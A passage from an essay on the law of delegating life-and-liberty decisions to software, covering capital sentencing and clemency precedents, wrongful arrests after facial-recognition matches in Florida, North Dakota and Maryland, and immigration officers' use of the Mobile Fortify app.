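Some of the Court's other rules for capital cases limit a program more directly. *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) struck down a law that made death automatic for first-degree murder. The lead opinion objected that the law treated convicted people as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass". Sandra Lockett, the defendant in *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), had waited in the getaway car while an accomplice killed a pawnbroker. Ohio's statute listed three grounds for sparing a murderer, and a minor part in the crime was not among them. The lead opinion held that a sentencer must be free to consider anything about the defendant's character, record or crime that the defence offers as a reason for mercy.

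A program with fixed inputs has the same fault as Ohio's list. If its designers left out childhood abuse, the program cannot take it into account, and neither could a jury that had to follow its output. A language model that processes the whole trial record could take in every piece of mitigating evidence, but it would be hard to check how much the evidence affected the result.

Justice O'Connor wrote in *California v. Brown* (1987) that a death sentence should reflect a "reasoned moral response to the defendant's background, character, and crime", and a majority adopted the phrase in *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989). She was distinguishing moral judgment from mere sympathy, a distinction that language models might also be able to draw. A model might produce a moral response if that means only a conclusion that follows from moral reasons. But if the response has to come from someone to whom the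 defendant's life matters, a model that cannot care about anything cannot give it, however good its reasons look. The justices did not have to choose between these readings, because every sentencer they had dealt with was human.

The law is firmer about the facts that make a murder eligible for the death penalty. The prosecution must prove at least one of these aggravating facts, for example that the killing was for money, before anyone can choose death. *Ring v. Arizona* (2002) held that the right to a jury trial requires the jury, not the judge, to find that fact. *Hurst v. Florida* (2016) applied this rule to Florida, where the jury advised and the judge made the findings, and the Court wrote that "a jury's mere recommendation is not enough". A state that cannot give these findings to a judge can hardly give them to a program, so the imagined law that lets a recommendation of death stand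 would fail on this ground if it also covered eligibility.

The protection weakens once the jury has found those facts. In *McKinney v. Arizona* (2020), the Court said that the Constitution does not require a jury to weigh the aggravating facts against the reasons for mercy, and it allowed a state appeal court to redo the weighing after a sentencing error. That is hard to reconcile with Marshall's view that appeal judges are badly placed to decide who should die, although he was describing the original sentencing decision and *McKinney* concerned the correction of an earlier sentence.

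### Predicting future violence

In Texas, a prediction can determine whether a convicted murderer may be executed. Jurors must decide whether there is "a probability" that the defendant would commit violent crimes and so be a continuing threat to society. Unless all twelve answer yes, he gets life without parole. If all twelve do, they then consider whether anything about him or the crime calls for a life sentence instead.

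In the late 1970s, Thomas Barefoot's jury heard from two psychiatrists who had never examined him. One of them, James Grigson, put the chance of future violence at "one hundred percent and absolute". In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that when psychiatrists predicted long-term violence, they were wrong at least two times out of three. The Court allowed the testimony anyway, reasoning that defence lawyers could cross-examine the experts and call their own, and that jurors could sort good evidence from bad, and Texas executed Barefoot in 1984.

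A tested risk score would probably do better than Grigson, and a defence expert could at least compare its past predictions with what happened. Suppose that a well-calibrated program puts Dunn's chance of serious violence in prison at 30 percent. Jurors who fully believed the figure would still have to decide whether a risk of that size is a reason to kill a man, because the Texas statute does not define how high the probability has to be. Huq would let machines make predictions but not moral judgments. That division is hard to apply to the Texas question because the moral judgment is part of the prediction. The data also have a gap, because if Texas executes a prisoner, nobody can find out whether the prediction about him was wrong.

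In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), Duane Buck's own lawyers had called a psychologist, Walter Quijano, as a witness. Quijano thought on the whole that Buck was unlikely to be violent in prison, but he also testified that being Black was statistically associated with more violence. The Court ruled that Buck's lawyers had failed him by presenting this testimony. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the argument that it was too brief to matter, writing that "some toxins can be deadly in small doses". A program that used race as an input would almost certainly be unlawful after *Buck*. But a program can reach similar results through neighbourhood or age at first arrest, without the explicit mention of race that allowed the Court to object to Quijano's testimony. In one experiment, language models chose death more often for defendants who spoke African American English.

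### Clemency

The rules about jurors do not apply to the officials who decide on clemency. In *Ohio Adult Parole Authority v. Woodard* (1998), a prisoner complained that Ohio had given him too little notice of his clemency interview and had not let his lawyer attend, and he lost. But O'Connor, writing for four justices, said that due process still requires some minimal safeguards, and that a court might step in if, for example, an official flipped a coin to decide whether to grant clemency. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that due process applies, which made a majority on that point.

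A program that compared petitions by a consistent method would be less arbitrary than a coin flip, and perhaps less arbitrary than some governors, so due process would probably not stop a governor from adopting its output every time. But a governor who did so would give up the freedom to break with past practice. In November 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom announced that he was commuting every death sentence in the state to life without parole. He cited nearly three decades of openly opposing the death penalty, as Faheid and Sayers (2026) report in *Newsom commutes sentences of all California death row prisoners*. Segura (2026), in *After Democrats' Midterm Romp, What's Stopping Governors From Commuting Death Sentences?*, puts the number of people spared at 548. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, it was the largest mass commutation of death sentences in American history,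 so a program trained on earlier clemency decisions in capital cases would have had no example on that scale.

American law requires individual judgment before the state imposes a death sentence but not before an official lifts one, so Newsom did not need to find that each of the 548 deserved mercy. A constitutional clause could draw the same distinction by requiring a human to make every decision that moves a prisoner towards execution, while leaving a legislature free to let a program stop an execution.

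Military law already requires such a human decision. The armed forces may not carry out a death sentence until the President approves it. President Trump approved the sentence of Nidal Hasan, who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, and set his execution for 3 December 2026. The Death Penalty Information Center reports that on 24 November Hasan asked a federal court in Kansas for a stay.

### The execution

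The people who carry out an execution do not choose the sentence, but they can refuse to take part, as the anaesthesiologists in the Morales case did. Prisons tend to organise the work so that nobody feels like the one who killed the prisoner. Michael Osofsky, Albert Bandura and Philip Zimbardo studied this in *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (2005). Bandura theorised that people can act against their own moral standards if they avoid blaming themselves, for instance by seeing the responsibility as someone else's or the victim as less than human.

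The three psychologists surveyed staff at three prisons in the American South. Members of the execution teams were the most likely to justify the killing, disown responsibility for it and dehumanise the prisoner. Staff who supported the prisoner and the families were the least likely to do so, and guards with no part in executions fell in between. One cannot tell from a survey like this whether the work changed the executioners or whether people who already thought this way were more willing to join the team. Either way, the result weakens the hope that a human executioner will act as a moral check.

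In the 1980s Fred Leuchter, a Massachusetts maker of execution equipment, built a lethal injection machine that seems to have been designed to spread responsibility for the execution. Missouri and some other states bought it. In the usual account, two operators each pressed a button, and a computer chose which button released the drugs, then erased the record of its choice. Much of this account comes from Leuchter, who admitted in 1991 that he had presented himself as an engineer without being registered as one, so the detail about the erased record deserves some caution. The idea of spreading responsibility is older than computers. Utah has loaded one rifle in its firing squad with a blank so that every shooter can hope to have fired the blank, whereas South Carolina's squad in 2025 had live rounds in all three rifles.

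Even if the account of Leuchter's machine is right, the computer only hid which operator's button had worked and did not decide that anyone should die. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in November 2021, provides that as a rule "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". This provision fits the earlier decisions better than this one, since it plainly covers a death sentence issued by a program, and arguably a refusal of clemency. But the recommendation is not binding, "as a rule" leaves room for exceptions, and the text does not specify when a jury that follows a program's advice has ceded the decision.

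### AI in capital cases so far

The documented uses of AI in recent capital cases are in presenting evidence or announcing a result. Prosecutors in Weber County, Utah, want a third death sentence for Douglas Lovell, who murdered Joyce Yost in 1985 to stop her testifying that he had raped her. The Utah Supreme Court undid the first two. Yost's testimony from an early hearing survives only as a transcript, so prosecutors used ElevenLabs software to copy her voice and asked the judge to let them play it to the jury.

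At a hearing in August 2026, a computer scientist for the defence warned that jurors might treat the voice as real even if they knew that it was not, according to KSL's *Tech experts warn against using AI clone of murdered woman's voice*. He added that nobody could check whether Yost had spoken the words in that way, since no recording exists. ElevenLabs then refused to license its software for the purpose, and the prosecutors could not find another supplier. They therefore gave up the plan in November, before the judge had ruled, according to KSL's *Prosecutors abandon plan to use AI simulation of murdered woman's voice*.

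The Arizona Supreme Court has used AI to announce a death penalty ruling made by human justices. In August 2025 it posted a video in which an AI avatar of a young man, called Daniel, said the court had upheld the death sentence of Jasper Rushing, who had murdered his cellmate. Phoenix New Times' *Arizona court explained death penalty ruling with 'dystopian' AI video* describes how Chief Justice Ann Timmer drafts such scripts with ChatGPT, edits them and sends them to the other justices for approval. Destiny Garcia, of a group that campaigns against the death penalty, objected that survivors of violence "don't want justice delivered by an algorithm". Timmer called the criticism fair and considered using older, more serious-looking avatars for death penalty rulings.

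## Arrest warrants based on facial recognition

Software has so far had little part in deciding whom American states execute, but facial recognition has already helped to put innocent people in jail. In cases from Florida, North Dakota and Maryland, a program suggested the wrong person and the police then obtained a warrant. The program had no legal power to arrest anyone and people took every formal step, so the cases give some idea of how much human approval protects a suspect.

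### How a search finds lookalikes

A search starts with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, often from a security camera. The program turns the face into a numerical code, compares it with the codes of photographs in a database, and scores each for similarity. It then lists the highest-scoring photographs, and the list may contain dozens or even hundreds of faces. Florida's system, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driving licence photographs, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other lawyers filed for Robert Dillon.

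A score of 93 percent measures only how close the two codes are, on a scale that depends on the program's design. It does not mean there is a 93 percent chance that the two pictures show the same person. The program can return its closest faces even when the culprit is not in the database, and then every name on the list is wrong. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but also a stranger who looks very much like him. Blurred or shadowed probe images make mistakes more likely.

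Police often follow a facial recognition search with a photo lineup, in which a witness tries to identify the culprit among about six photographs. One shows the suspect, and the others, called fillers, show people known to be innocent whom the police chose because they resemble him. The witness's choice is new evidence if the police found the suspect through, say, a fingerprint. After a facial recognition search, however, the suspect is in the lineup because he looks like the culprit, while the fillers were chosen only for looking like the suspect. He will probably be the closest match even if he is innocent, so the witness may repeat the program's mistake. The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches in the United States, and in more than half of them a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup of this kind.

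### Robert Dillon

On the night of 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. She refused and called her mother. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen, and the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent images of the man to other police agencies. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a facial recognition search and reported that Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, was "a 93% match on facial features".

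O'Connell called Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Dillon recalls O'Connell replying that he was convinced Dillon was the man. In January 2024 the restaurant's manager picked Dillon out of six photographs and wrote that she was 100 percent sure. She had been busy during the incident and had not heard everything the man said to the girl, but knew him as a regular customer. The police never showed the girl the photographs.

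After six months with no further entries in the file, O'Connell sent a warrant request to the State Attorney's Office, the local prosecutors. Judge London Kite signed the warrant the next day, 1 August 2024. The application mentioned the 93 percent match and the manager's choice. According to the complaint, it left out several things that O'Connell knew:

- The manager had called the culprit a regular, and Dillon lived 300 miles away.
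- Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.
- Dillon had denied everything and described his scar.
- The probe image was poor, and the department's own policy treated search results strictly as leads.

On 30 November 2026, the lawyers asked the court to accept an amended complaint. Torpey (2026) reports in *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* that the new version adds that other facial recognition searches had given contradictory results, which the judge never saw.

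A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August 2024. He spent the night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to pay for bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October. He had sent them text messages indicating he had worked a normal day when the crime took place, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Dillon sued in June 2026. The case is still before a federal court, and no trial has tested his allegations.

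The agencies involved have mostly held one another responsible. Jacksonville Beach police said going ahead with a warrant was solely the State Attorney's decision. The sheriff whose sergeant had reported the match said he would "probably kick you out of my office" for offering a match as probable cause. The sheriff's office that runs the database blamed the Jacksonville Beach officer. Although people made all the choices, it is still hard to hold anyone accountable for the result.

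### Angela Lipps

In the spring of 2025 a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in West Fargo ran a facial recognition search, which produced a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother who had never been to North Dakota. The search used the photograph on the fake card, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). This was a weak basis for identifying the thief, because the photograph on a forged card may not show the person carrying it. Lipps's lawsuit alleges that her build, facial features and tattoos did not match those of the woman on the bank's cameras.

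A Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, asked for the arrest warrant. The police had compared the suspect with Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures, but nobody had contacted her. The police chief later stressed that prosecutors had decided there was enough evidence to charge her, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. ABC News does not name the judge who issued the warrant. According to ABC, the lawsuit mainly alleges that Heck did not investigate properly. Dillon's lawyers, by contrast, accuse O'Connell of withholding facts he already had. A warrant application can lack the most important fact without concealing anything if nobody has checked where the suspect was.

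US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*. Some of that time was spent resolving alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. In North Dakota, she could not pay the $100,000 bail. Her lawyer then obtained bank records showing that she had been buying cigarettes and depositing Social Security cheques in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. By the time the case ended on Christmas Eve, 163 days after her arrest, she had lost her home and car.

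Prosecutors can still refile the charges if they find new evidence. The police chief acknowledged "investigative errors" in March 2026 and said the facial recognition tool should not have been used, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). Lipps sued the city and Heck in September. The city denies her claims and has asked the court to dismiss the suit permanently.

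### Kimberlee Williams

Around New Year 2020, somebody impersonated account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. An investigator for the bank sent a security camera image to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. A list member ran a facial recognition search and replied with the name and photograph of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland.

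Yu and Wessler, two lawyers at the ACLU, describe how the result was then passed on with less and less information about its source. The bank's investigator told Montgomery County police that facial recognition had identified Williams, but not who had run the search or how. The police in the other two counties heard only that somebody had "recognized" the thief as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery County case, so the anonymous search result looked to them like another force's police work.

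Detectives compared the photographs, thought the two women looked alike, and obtained warrants. Yu and Wessler do not identify the officials who issued them, but say that the police concealed their use of facial recognition from the court. The detectives also did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland. Her social media posts were tagged with locations in Oklahoma.

On 23 June 2021, Williams went along on her daughter's food delivery to a military base in Oklahoma, where guards found the warrants. She spent six months in jail, first in Oklahoma and then in two Maryland counties, before prosecutors dropped the last charges in December. In April 2026 the ACLU wrote to the three police departments on her behalf, seeking accountability and policy changes.

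### Who may issue a warrant

A prosecutor's finding of probable cause, which Fargo's police chief cited in defending the arrest of Lipps, is not enough under the Constitution. Florida once let prosecutors charge people and keep them in jail without a judge's review. In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled that someone arrested without a warrant may not be held for long unless a judicial officer finds probable cause. Prosecutors cannot make that finding because they are trying to win the case. In 1948, Justice Robert Jackson had given a similar reason for requiring warrants. He wanted a neutral magistrate to draw conclusions from the evidence, not an officer "engaged in the often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime".

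The neutral person need not be a judge or even a lawyer. Tampa allowed municipal court clerks to issue arrest warrants for breaches of city ordinances, and a man arrested for impaired driving on such a warrant objected. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), a unanimous Court ruled against him. It held that anyone who issues a warrant must be neutral and able to determine whether probable cause exists. The clerks worked for the court, not the police, and the justices saw no reason why a clerk could not tell whether the evidence pointed to impaired driving. Maryland still uses court commissioners, who need not be lawyers, to issue many arrest warrants.

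A program might meet both requirements. It has no career or working relationship with detectives to protect. But its neutrality would depend on who chose and adjusted it. In *Connally v. Georgia* (1977), the Court held that a justice of the peace was not neutral because he earned five dollars for each warrant he issued and nothing for each one he refused. A company that sold its warrant program to police departments would have a similar interest in having warrants approved. The ability requirement would be harder for a simple checklist program to meet, because the Court has described probable cause as a "fluid concept" that does not reduce to neat rules. This is much less of an obstacle for a language model that can assess a whole affidavit and point out what is missing.

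The reasons given in *Shadwick* therefore do not exclude a machine magistrate, although the justices plainly had people in mind. They also left open whether a state could give the power to issue warrants to someone wholly outside the judicial branch. A defender of human magistrates would have to rely instead on the arguments from refusal and blame.

A machine magistrate might not have saved Dillon. It would have received the same affidavit as Judge Kite, which omitted the licence plate results. A well-designed program might have required the number of faces the search returned and the suspect's place of residence before proceeding, but a printed form could request the same information.

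### How long judges spend

*Shadwick* assumes that the magistrate really examines the application. *Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) studied how closely judges do this, using 33,465 search warrant applications that more than 3,200 officers filed in Utah between March 2017 and January 2020. Nearly 120 judges and magistrates reviewed them. Utah's electronic system records to the second when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides, so the researchers could separate reading time from time in the queue.

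The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved one application in ten within a minute. They approved over 93 percent on first submission and 98 percent eventually. An average adult reads about 238 words of nonfiction a minute, or roughly 700 in three minutes, though judges probably read legal documents faster and can skip standard passages. The researchers allowed for repeated and unnecessary text and still concluded that judges had skimmed or not fully read at least half of the approved applications. In a random sample, they found approved warrants that were unconstitutionally vague or rested on uncorroborated evidence.

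A 98 percent approval rate could simply mean that officers apply only when they have good evidence. That explains the short review times less well, since a judge has to read an application to know that it is good. Still, some judges spent seven times as long as colleagues in the same district, and a few applications went through several revisions, so the review was not always a formality. The text of rejected applications was not available, and the study's figures do not cover arrest warrants. But Utah's on-call judges usually handle arrest warrants during the same shifts, along with protective orders and early bail decisions, and it would be surprising if they read the arrest warrant applications much more slowly.

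Tech Policy Press argues that the inconvenience of going to see a judge used to discourage police from making weak warrant applications. That may be true, but reviews were already quick before the software existed. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which observers sat in on 84 warrant proceedings and recorded a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds.

More time would have helped only a limited amount, because judges reviewing warrant applications hear only from the police. A suspect who knew about the warrant could flee. A judge who spent an hour on Dillon's application would still not have learned about the scar or the licence plates. In all three cases, the evidence that mattered came from outside the police account, in bank records, text messages or location tags. Lipps's lawyer asked for her bank records at once, but the police did not meet with Lipps and her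 lawyer until December, five months after the arrest.

The warrant procedure did not prevent Dillon's arrest, but it made O'Connell swear to a written account that lawyers could later compare with his file. Dillon's lawsuit rests largely on that comparison. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a warrant fails if an officer knowingly or recklessly included a falsehood that it depended on, and courts have extended this rule to omissions. A signed account can therefore help establish responsibility after an arrest.

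### The police case and the missing numbers

Facial recognition can give police a name when they have only a picture. New York's police received 9,850 requests for searches in 2019 and found 2,510 possible matches, including some in 68 murder cases. Some of those investigations might have had no suspect without a possible match, although a match alone does not solve a case. Witnesses also misidentify people when no software is used. In News4JAX (2026), the government affairs specialist Ann Liebschutz says that the tools have improved rapidly and that investigators can avoid mistaken arrests by applying proper standards before they seek a warrant.

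The trade publication Biometric Update also mostly blames police practice. It notes that the best programs now show very small differences in accuracy between demographic groups, although many others are still less accurate for some groups. Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black, but Dillon and Kimberlee Williams are white.

Nobody publishes a national count of arrests that began with a facial recognition search, so the fifteen known wrongful arrests cannot be turned into an error rate. Fifteen is small compared with the likely number of searches. Clearview AI, which sells one of the main systems, said in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches on it. But most searches do not lead to an arrest, so dividing wrongful arrests by searches would not show how often such arrests are wrong.

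The count of 15 is also a minimum. News4JAX, citing Dillon's lawyers, reports more than two dozen since 2019. Many defendants never learn that police used facial recognition. Dillon, Lipps and Williams could all show that they lived hundreds of miles from the crime, but an innocent person who lived two streets away and had no receipts might have pleaded guilty. Even people whom prosecutors clear may not get their old lives back. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a Jacksonville man who lost $45,000 and whose police report remained after a judge ordered it erased.

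### Rules about corroboration

The most common legal remedy is a sole-basis rule, under which a system's output may inform a decision but may not be the only ground for it. Washington State applies such a rule to the use of facial recognition to establish probable cause. Jacksonville Beach police policy also told officers not to act "solely" on a search result. O'Connell could say he had complied, because he also had the manager's identification.

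In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop and held him for about thirty hours. A facial recognition search had ranked an old licence photograph of him ninth on its list. A security contractor who had seen only the video of the theft then picked him out of a photo lineup. Under the June 2024 settlement of his lawsuit, Detroit police may not seek an arrest warrant based only on a search result and a photo lineup. They also need independent evidence, such as proof that the suspect was near the scene. Indiana has put a similar rule into state law.

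This rule would have stopped the application against Dillon. It would have stopped the applications against Lipps and Kimberlee Williams only if a detective's own comparison of the photographs did not count as independent evidence. That comparison should not count, because the program selected the face for its resemblance. The ACLU also cites an average error rate of about 30 percent for professional examiners in simulated tasks. Maryland has required additional, independently obtained evidence since October 2024, three years after Williams's arrest. Even this requirement would be hard to enforce if, as in her case, some of the police did not know that anyone had run a search.

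Virginia instead barred police in 2022 from using a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause. This keeps judges from giving too much weight to a figure like 93 percent. But a judge may then see that a witness confidently identified the suspect without learning that facial recognition software had first selected the suspect's face. A better rule might give the match no weight as evidence but require police to disclose the search. At least twenty jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, avoid the problem by banning police use of the technology.

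In November 2026 S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, allowed a wrongful-arrest suit against a detective to proceed, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, had been jailed over a fraudulent cheque, although he had not been at the bank. The ruling comes early in the case and does not bind other courts. It also leaves open whether a lineup built around the program's choice counts as corroboration. Meredith thought that a magistrate would probably have refused the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. That assumes the magistrate would have read the application closely, and the Utah figures suggest that many applications are not read closely.

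## Street arrests with the Mobile Fortify app

In the Florida, North Dakota and Maryland cases, months passed between the facial recognition search and the arrest, and police needed a warrant first. With Mobile Fortify, a phone app, US immigration officers can search for a face and arrest the person within minutes, often without a warrant. Two agencies of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) use it: Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which finds and deports people inside the country, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which developed the app and includes the Border Patrol.

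### What a scan does

The officer photographs someone's face with a phone, and the app sends the image to the Traveler Verification Service, which CBP built to check travellers at airports and borders. If no face matches, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints, and the app compares them with the government's largest biometric database. A DHS privacy analysis, summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, describes these steps. Common Dreams reports that the app can draw on more than 200 million images and that a match brings up a name, date of birth, nationality and information about immigration status.

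The app may identify the wrong person, or it may identify the right person but show an outdated record, such as one from before the person became a citizen. A scan with no match proves little, because a citizen who has never travelled abroad may have no photograph in the border systems.

ICE does not let people decline a scan. DHS keeps the photographs and fingerprints for 15 years, including those of citizens and those that match nothing. In 2023 a CBP official in New York assured a documentary maker that the agency stored citizens' data for no more than 12 hours, according to Mother Jones (2026).

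### A "definitive" match

In October 2025 Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told lawmakers that they regarded an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. By his account, an officer could ignore evidence of citizenship, even a birth certificate, if the app showed that the person was an alien. This account is second-hand and comes from a critic who called this use of the app unconstitutional.

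DHS's public statements do not settle whether he is right. It first said it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", although CBP confirmed that its agents used the app. DHS later told the Washington Post that the app had "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" on data, according to Vanderbilt Law School. Neither statement addresses what an officer should do when a match conflicts with a birth certificate. Kristi Noem, as Homeland Security secretary, denied that immigration agents had arrested or detained any American citizens. The news organisation ProPublica had counted more than 170 such detentions, though not all involved the app.

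DHS once had a rule against relying on facial recognition alone, but it was only agency policy, set out in a 2023 directive. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and other groups quoted the directive in a letter to DHS (EPIC, 2025) and pointed out that CBP itself checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match. According to the lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago, DHS had rescinded the directive by 14 February 2025. Nine months later, the groups were still asking DHS whether the directive was in force.

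### Two names for one woman

During an immigration raid in Oregon in 2025, agents used the app on a woman they had already detained. It returned two different names, both wrong, according to a CBP official's testimony reported in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*.

The agent testified that the woman was in handcuffs and looking down, so he moved her to photograph her face, and she cried out in pain. The first result was a woman named Maria, which he rated "a maybe". Agents called out the name to see whether she would react. When she did not, they took another photograph, and the app returned a different woman. The agent thought this match was possible but was not sure. The app gave him no confidence score, so he had to compare the faces himself. Asked what had given him probable cause, he mentioned that she spoke Spanish, that she was with people who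 appeared to be non-citizens, and the possible facial recognition match.

This agent did not treat the first result as definitive, so officers evidently do not always defer to the app. But he still counted a possible match among his reasons for holding her, although the app had returned two different names for her face, which suggested that it could not identify her. Agents had handcuffed her before they scanned her, so the app did not cause the initial detention, but it gave them a further reason to continue it.

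### Arrests that no judge approves

Immigration arrests are usually civil because their purpose is to deport the person, not to punish a crime. Unlike criminal arrests, they don't require prompt review by a judge. After an arrest without a warrant, an immigration officer examines the case, and the agency normally has 48 hours to decide whether to keep the person in custody. An immigration judge may consider release later, but immigration judges work for the Justice Department, not the independent courts.

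When officers do have a warrant, it is usually an administrative one, signed by an authorised agency official. An ICE supervisor who wants more arrests would hardly be the neutral person that *Shadwick* requires in criminal cases. But Congress has long allowed officials to order arrests for deportation, and the Supreme Court pointed to that history in *Abel v. United States* (1960). *Judge orders release of dozens of immigrants detained illegally by ICE* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that some arrests in the Chicago area involved blank warrants and that an appeals court was still reviewing those cases in February 2026. If an officer can fill in a name after stopping someone, the warrant does not show that anyone considered that person's case beforehand.

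Under federal law, an immigration officer can arrest someone without a warrant only if the officer has reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before the officer can get a warrant. Courts treat "reason to believe" as probable cause. Under a court-supervised agreement in the Chicago area, officers had to consider the person's home, family, job, community ties and any past attempts to evade immigration enforcement, according to NPR Illinois (2026). People with strong local ties are more likely to turn up for their hearings.

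Mobile Fortify is of little use for this second question, the risk of escape. It may show an earlier encounter with immigration officers, but not whether someone has a job to go to or children at school. So even a correct match cannot by itself justify an arrest without a warrant. If officers skip the question of escape, however, the match may be their only basis for the arrest.

Several courts have found that officers skip it. In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered immigration agents in Oregon to stop arresting people without warrants unless they are likely to escape, according to Associated Press' *ICE agents can’t make warrantless arrests in Oregon unless there’s a risk* (2026). The order lasts while the lawsuit continues. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., had imposed a similar limit in the *Escobar Molina PI decision* (2025). In Chicago, Judge Jeffrey Cummings ordered the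 release of four people arrested without warrants and told the government to resend its policy on such arrests to officers nationwide, Capitol News Illinois reports. These rulings require an officer to judge each person individually, although none of them was about the app.

### An officer with nothing left to decide

Suppose an officer stops a woman who says she is a citizen and shows an Ohio birth certificate. The officer questions her, examines the certificate and believes her. The app then matches her face to a foreign citizen with no right to be in the country. If agency policy makes the match definitive, the officer must arrest her anyway. A human stops, questions and handcuffs her, but the app's match determines whether she is treated as a citizen, and her freedom depends on that.

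The officer checked the result and thought it was wrong, so automation bias does not explain this arrest. Training officers to be more sceptical would not help, because under the policy their doubts have no effect.

Thompson's account is slightly different, since he said an officer *may* ignore a birth certificate, not that the officer must. EPIC and the other groups also describe this as discretion. An officer could therefore believe the woman and let her go. But if the match later proved correct, he would have to explain why he released her, whereas an officer who arrested her by mistake could point to the policy. So a permissive rule may lead to much the same arrests as a mandatory one.

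Something similar happened to Juan Carlos Lopez-Gomez, a U.S. citizen born in Georgia, in April 2025, before the reported launch of Mobile Fortify. Florida police arrested him under a state immigration law that a court had suspended. ICE asked the jail to hold him, citing "biometric confirmation of his identity". His mother brought his birth certificate to court, and a county judge found it authentic but said she had no power to release him because of ICE's request. He remained in jail because the decision belonged to ICE, and was released that evening after a public outcry.

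A version of the app for local police gives the officer even less to decide. CBP launched Mobile Identify in November 2025 for police who help with immigration enforcement under agreements with ICE. After a scan, the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE, so that it can detain the person, or to let the person go. A local officer who knows little immigration law has few grounds for disagreeing. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies access to a facial recognition app. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reports that some local police already had one.

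Officers still choose whom to scan, and DHS policy gives them wide discretion. According to the Illinois lawsuit, they may use the app on anyone they encounter and on that person's associates, without any particular reason to suspect them. A constitutional clause that only required a human to make every arrest would not change this practice, because officers already make the arrests. To prevent this kind of delegation, the clause would have to forbid agencies from ordering officers to put a system's output above other evidence.

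### The government's reasons

ICE told its officers to use the app to identify people "whose identity ICE officers do not know". Many people carry no identification, and citizens generally do not have to. Without the app, an officer who doubts someone's answer may take that person to an office for fingerprinting, which can take hours. A scan is much faster and can end a mistaken detention. According to the lawsuit, agents in Chicago handcuffed Jesus Gutierrez, a citizen without identification, put him in an unmarked car, and released him after a scan confirmed his citizenship.

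One can also reasonably argue that a birth certificate should not settle the matter, because American birth certificates have no photograph and the person holding a genuine one may be someone else. A face match can help establish who the holder is, but an officer also needs the certificate as evidence of where that person was born. A conflict between the two is a reason to investigate further, as CBP does at the border, rather than to disregard one of them.

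DHS says the app's matching threshold is deliberately high. A high threshold reduces false matches but makes the app miss more true ones. The threshold did not prevent the two wrong names in Oregon. According to the lawsuit, the app had been used more than 100,000 times by January 2026, but, as with police searches, the number of uses does not give an error rate.

The example of Gutierrez suggests a compromise in which a match could free someone but not justify an arrest. A wrong match would then usually mean that ICE missed someone it could have deported, rather than that it jailed a citizen. The compromise would still burden people who have done nothing wrong. Near a high school in Aurora, Illinois, Border Patrol agents stopped two teenagers, one of whom said he was a citizen but had no identification. An agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?", and pointed a phone at the boy's face.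 Rivera, Markoff and colleagues (2026), in *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors*, report that state lawmakers objected to the scanning of children. A tool that shortens each detention could still increase the number of detentions if agents stop more people because checking them is easy.

### The lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago

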